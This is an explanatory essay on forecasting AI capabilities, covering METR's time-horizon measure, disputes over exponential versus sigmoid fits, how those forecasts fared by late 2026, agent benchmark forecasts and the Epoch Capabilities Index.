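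An error of 3 points can change the ranking of collections only if it differs between them. For the same reason, a small model's scores can rank collections well even when they are far below the large model's. Ranking at one size must fail when the curves of two collections cross. Magnusson and colleagues often saw this, though noise made it hard to tell real crossings from chance. Scores from repeated billion-parameter runs on the same collection had a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so no method could reliably pick the better of two nearly tied collections.

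Changing the measurement helped more than changing the formula. When the team scored small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer instead of by accuracy, it could predict the better collection more than 80% of the time on five benchmarks, using 0.01% of the target's compute. Two of these benchmarks were coding tests that are too hard for small models to pass. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' result, since the probability of the correct answer is calculated before any comparison with the wrong ones. The change didn't work for two mathematics tests, where small models were still almost useless for predicting accuracy.

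A ranking doesn't show how good the large model will be. The simplest ways to forecast that are to predict no change or to extend a straight line. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared both with a fitted law in *When Does Generating More Help?*. They had a large model write r correct solutions to each of a fixed set of mathematics or physics questions, trained a smaller model on them, and measured its accuracy P. Their law, P(r) = P∞ − A·r^(−α), is a power law that levels off at a ceiling, P∞. They fitted it for r up to 16 and forecast accuracy at r = 32, twice the largest value used in the fit, for eight combinations of models and subjects.

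| Forecast | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Fitted law | 0.45 |
| Straight line against log r | 0.54 |
| No change from r = 16 | 0.85 |

The fitted law beats the straight line by 0.09 points, a lead too small for eight forecasts to establish. Repeated training runs at r = 32 typically differed by about 0.5 points, so each measured accuracy, an average of three runs, has a standard error of around 0.3 from noise alone. The law's lead over the no-change baseline is more convincing, and may be larger than reported, since the average accuracies that Guo and colleagues give for r = 16 and r = 32 imply an error of about 1.2 points for that baseline.

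Predicting no change did badly where accuracy was still climbing, and the straight line predicted too high where accuracy had begun to level off. The fitted law can follow both kinds of curve. At an extrapolation factor of 2, it hardly matters whether a forecaster uses the fitted law or the straight line, but the fitted law's flexibility should matter more at larger factors, where the straight line eventually predicts accuracy above 100%.

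## Do forecasts of AI capabilities over time face the same problem?

Many forecasts of AI progress plot what the best released models can do against the date and extend the trend, rather than predicting loss. As with loss, several curves can fit the points and then diverge, and the forecaster has less evidence for choosing among them.

One difference is that these forecasts plot capabilities against the date instead of a resource such as compute. The date stands in for everything developers change over time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, note that the training compute of leading language models has grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2 in 2019, doubling every 6 to 10 months. If that growth slowed, the trend over time could break even if the relation between compute and performance stayed the same.

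Each point is also a different recipe, and a forecaster who wants another point has to wait for the next release.

Finally, capability, unlike loss, has no formula that defines it. Someone has to construct a measure, and the choice of measure affects the shape of the trend.

### The time horizon

Kwa and colleagues work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI works on it. They calculated it as follows:

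1. Time skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. A task's length t is the geometric mean of the successful times. The 170 tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and the team had to estimate the length of 21 of them.
2. Have each AI model attempt every task about eight times.
3. For each model, fit p = σ(β·(log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When t = h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon.
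4. Fit a straight line to log h against the release date.

The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Requiring success 80% of the time made the horizons four to six times shorter but barely changed the doubling time, which was 204 days.

The slope of METR's time horizon trend is better determined than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope also matters more for long forecasts, because halving every horizon pushes the forecast date back by one doubling time,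 about seven months, while doubling the doubling time doubles the whole wait.

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate for when models would reach it was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval covers noise from the choice of tasks, runs and models. It leaves out future changes in the trend and any gap between the test tasks and real work, and they consider these omissions the larger part of the uncertainty. Like a bootstrap interval around a single scaling law, the interval is narrow because it doesn't account for the possibility that the fitted trend will fail to hold.

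### Why METR didn't fit a more flexible curve

The exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in log horizon with two constants, while a straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly. Because they had only 12 frontier models, Kwa and colleagues thought adding constants would more likely cause overfitting than improve the forecast.

They considered a double exponential, which in simplified form is log h = a + b·e^(ct). For small c, e^(ct) is close to 1 + ct, so log h is nearly linear in t and h grows almost exponentially. The extra constant matters only if growth is visibly speeding up. o3 lay above the long-run trend and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, which was some sign of a speed-up, but the team had too few models to rule out noise.

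They also argued that the horizon might eventually grow faster than exponentially. A system that could do every task an expert can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

A logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, has the opposite problem. Write it as

h(t) = H/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where H is the ceiling and t₀ is the inflection point, when h is half of H and absolute growth is fastest. Now compare it with the exponential H·e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

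h(t)/(H·e^(k(t − t₀))) = 1/(1 + e^(k(t − t₀))) = 1 − h(t)/H

A logistic curve at 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the exponential, and at 10% of its ceiling it is 10% below. Early on, the ceiling H and the inflection point t₀ affect the curve only through the product H·e^(−k·t₀). A forecaster can therefore make the ceiling ten times higher, move the inflection point later by ln(10)/k, and get almost the same early curve. With a doubling time of 207 days, that delay is 688 days.

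Suppose the latest model has a horizon of two hours. A curve with a ceiling of 20 hours is then 10% below the exponential, and a curve with a ceiling of 200 hours is 1% below it. No measurement of a single model's horizon is accurate enough to tell these three curves apart. This is why Kwa and colleagues considered it essentially impossible to predict a plateau before growth had begun to slow. Scaling-law extrapolation has the same problem when a break lies too far beyond the data to detect.

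### The case for a sigmoid

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth had already begun to slow. They fitted a logistic (sigmoid) curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper.

The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If horizons are in minutes, as in METR's data, the sigmoid was typically off by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

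That comparison favours the sigmoid for two reasons besides its extra constant. First, Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid's constants to minimize squared errors in the horizon itself, the same measure they then used for scoring, whereas METR's line minimizes errors in the logarithm. Second, squared errors in minutes give nearly all the weight to the newest models. Missing GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by 10% adds 188 to the sum of squares, while predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-2 adds about 0.001. The sigmoid could therefore be wrong by a large factor in the early years with almost no effect on its score. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

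Their second, mechanistic model multiplies a sigmoid for base models by a factor that grows along another sigmoid once developers train models to reason step by step before answering. The fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

Under this model, progress continues only if a new breakthrough starts another sigmoid before the last one flattens. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids keeps growing until the last inflection point, but at a falling proportional rate. One cannot tell from the horizons up to a given date how many more sigmoids will follow, so the dispute depends on whether to expect further breakthroughs, a question Ge and colleagues leave to others. They also say that continued exponential growth is plausible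 and that they meant to show how fragile the forecasts are.

### How the forecasts fared

The simple sigmoid failed almost immediately. Its ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures from around that date as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. A sigmoid with its inflection point between those values has a ceiling of about three and a half hours.

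*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, which is entirely above the ceiling. Ge and colleagues' data ended one model before Opus 4.5, although METR had added Opus 4.5 to its public chart in December 2025, before their paper appeared.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

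| Forecast | Horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid of Ge and colleagues | at most about 3.5 hours |
| 2019–2025 trend of Kwa and colleagues | about 7 hours |
| Cotra's median, made in January 2026 | 24 hours |
| Doubling every 143 days, starting from o3 | about 31 hours |
| Reported | about 40 hours |

The second row is calculated backwards from a horizon of 167 hours in mid-2029. Growth continued, as METR's long-run exponential predicted, but much faster. The second model of Ge and colleagues was no more accurate, since it followed METR's curve until July and then fell below it.

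The recent trend gave the best forecast, but a forecaster in 2025 had no reliable way to pick it out. When Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2024 and left out the shortest tasks, the doubling time was about three months. Starting from o3, that implies a time horizon of roughly 150 hours by November 2026, nearly four times the reported figure. A curve that bends upwards can also overshoot. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* included one that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, according to a commenter in tdo's thread who read the value off the chart. In August 2025, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

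The 40-hour measurement is also much less certain than the earlier ones. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the newest models failed too few of the tasks. METR had already enlarged the set in January, from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR (2026) acknowledged that this slightly changed the quantity being estimated. The November update added much longer tasks. The new tasks could therefore account for part of any change in the trend, but they could hardly explain the elevenfold gap between the sigmoid's ceiling and the latest figure.

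A plateau could still come later. If one sigmoid fails, that rules out only its own ceiling, and by the algebra above, the data so far would look the same with a higher ceiling.

### Forecasting agents' benchmark scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods before making a forecast. Each method starts from either training compute or release date. It then predicts a benchmark score directly, or first predicts an overall measure of ability and converts that into a score. The overall measure is either the main component of a model's results across many benchmarks or its Elo rating, a chess-style rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer.

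They backtested the methods on 38 language models, using earlier models to predict later ones. They then chose the method that predicts Elo from release date and benchmark score from Elo, and used it to forecast three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through tools. They forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and that agents whose developers had made little effort to get the most out of the model would solve 54%.

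The first forecast was somewhat high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the best agents failed on about 19% of the problems instead of the predicted 13%. The second forecast was about 20 points too low. By then, leading models could solve around three quarters of the problems with a very simple agent program. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it didn't account for models that spend more computation on each answer.

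The two errors point to a change in how developers improve agents. The forecasts assumed that elaborate agent software would keep adding a great deal to a model's score, but developers trained more of the needed skill into the models themselves. The backtest couldn't have revealed this change because its 38 models came from a public leaderboard that mostly tests knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, not work with tools.

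### One trend on three axes

The time horizon appears to grow exponentially, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen in a nearly straight line for long stretches. The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI, the research organization behind it, assumes that a model with ability C scores σ(α·(C − D)) on a benchmark of difficulty D, and estimates all the abilities and difficulties together.

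This is METR's formula with C in place of log h and D in place of log t. If the two measures track the same ability, linear growth in the index C corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon h. In the invented example below, the index gains 10 points and the horizon quadruples each year. The last column shows the chance of success on a 16-hour task, with β = 1.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Success on a 16-hour task |
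|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 hour | 6% |
| 1 | 110 | 4 hours | 20% |
| 2 | 120 | 16 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 130 | 64 hours | 80% |
| 4 | 140 | 256 hours | 94% |

The same progress is linear in the second column, exponential in the third, and S-shaped in the last. The last column levels off after year 2 only because scores are approaching the benchmark's maximum, so somebody who saw only that column might wrongly conclude that progress itself was levelling off.

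Task difficulty may not rise evenly with human time either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need for it. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the growth in measured horizons in those years may come from the uneven scale. But growth didn't slow once models had left that range, which suggests that underlying progress sped up.

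A real change of slope should appear on both axes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that Anthropic's progress on the ECI since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. A straight line fitted up to that date would have missed the change. If log horizon rises in proportion to the ECI, doubling the slope halves the doubling time. But the doubling time fell only from 143 days to 3.6 months, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That is at the bottom of METR's interval, although the two comparisons cover different models and periods. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

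### Does the axis need a natural unit?

A sceptic can object that none of these axes has a natural unit. Ten points on the ECI may not represent the same amount of ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top, so nobody can say whether AI is really improving linearly or exponentially.

But a forecast doesn't need such a unit. In the invented example, a forecaster predicting when models will reach a 64-hour horizon can extend the straight line in the index to 130 or the exponential in the horizon to 64 hours, and both give year 3. Redrawing a curve on another axis never changes the date at which it crosses a threshold, but fitting a new straight line on that axis does, because the new line is a different candidate law. The forecaster can choose between axes as between any other candidates, by checking which trend better predicted later models.

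This defence works for forecasts of dates but not of rates. "Twice as fast" on the ECI means twice as many points a year, and stretching the top of the scale would change that ratio. The defence also doesn't help if the threshold means little. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

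The gap may also be growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from the ECI with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Some of the gap may come from converting the index into horizons. But if the growth rates really differ, dividing every horizon by 33 won't correct the forecasts, and a trend that predicts performance on METR's tasks well could still give the wrong date for when AI can do equally long work inside a company.
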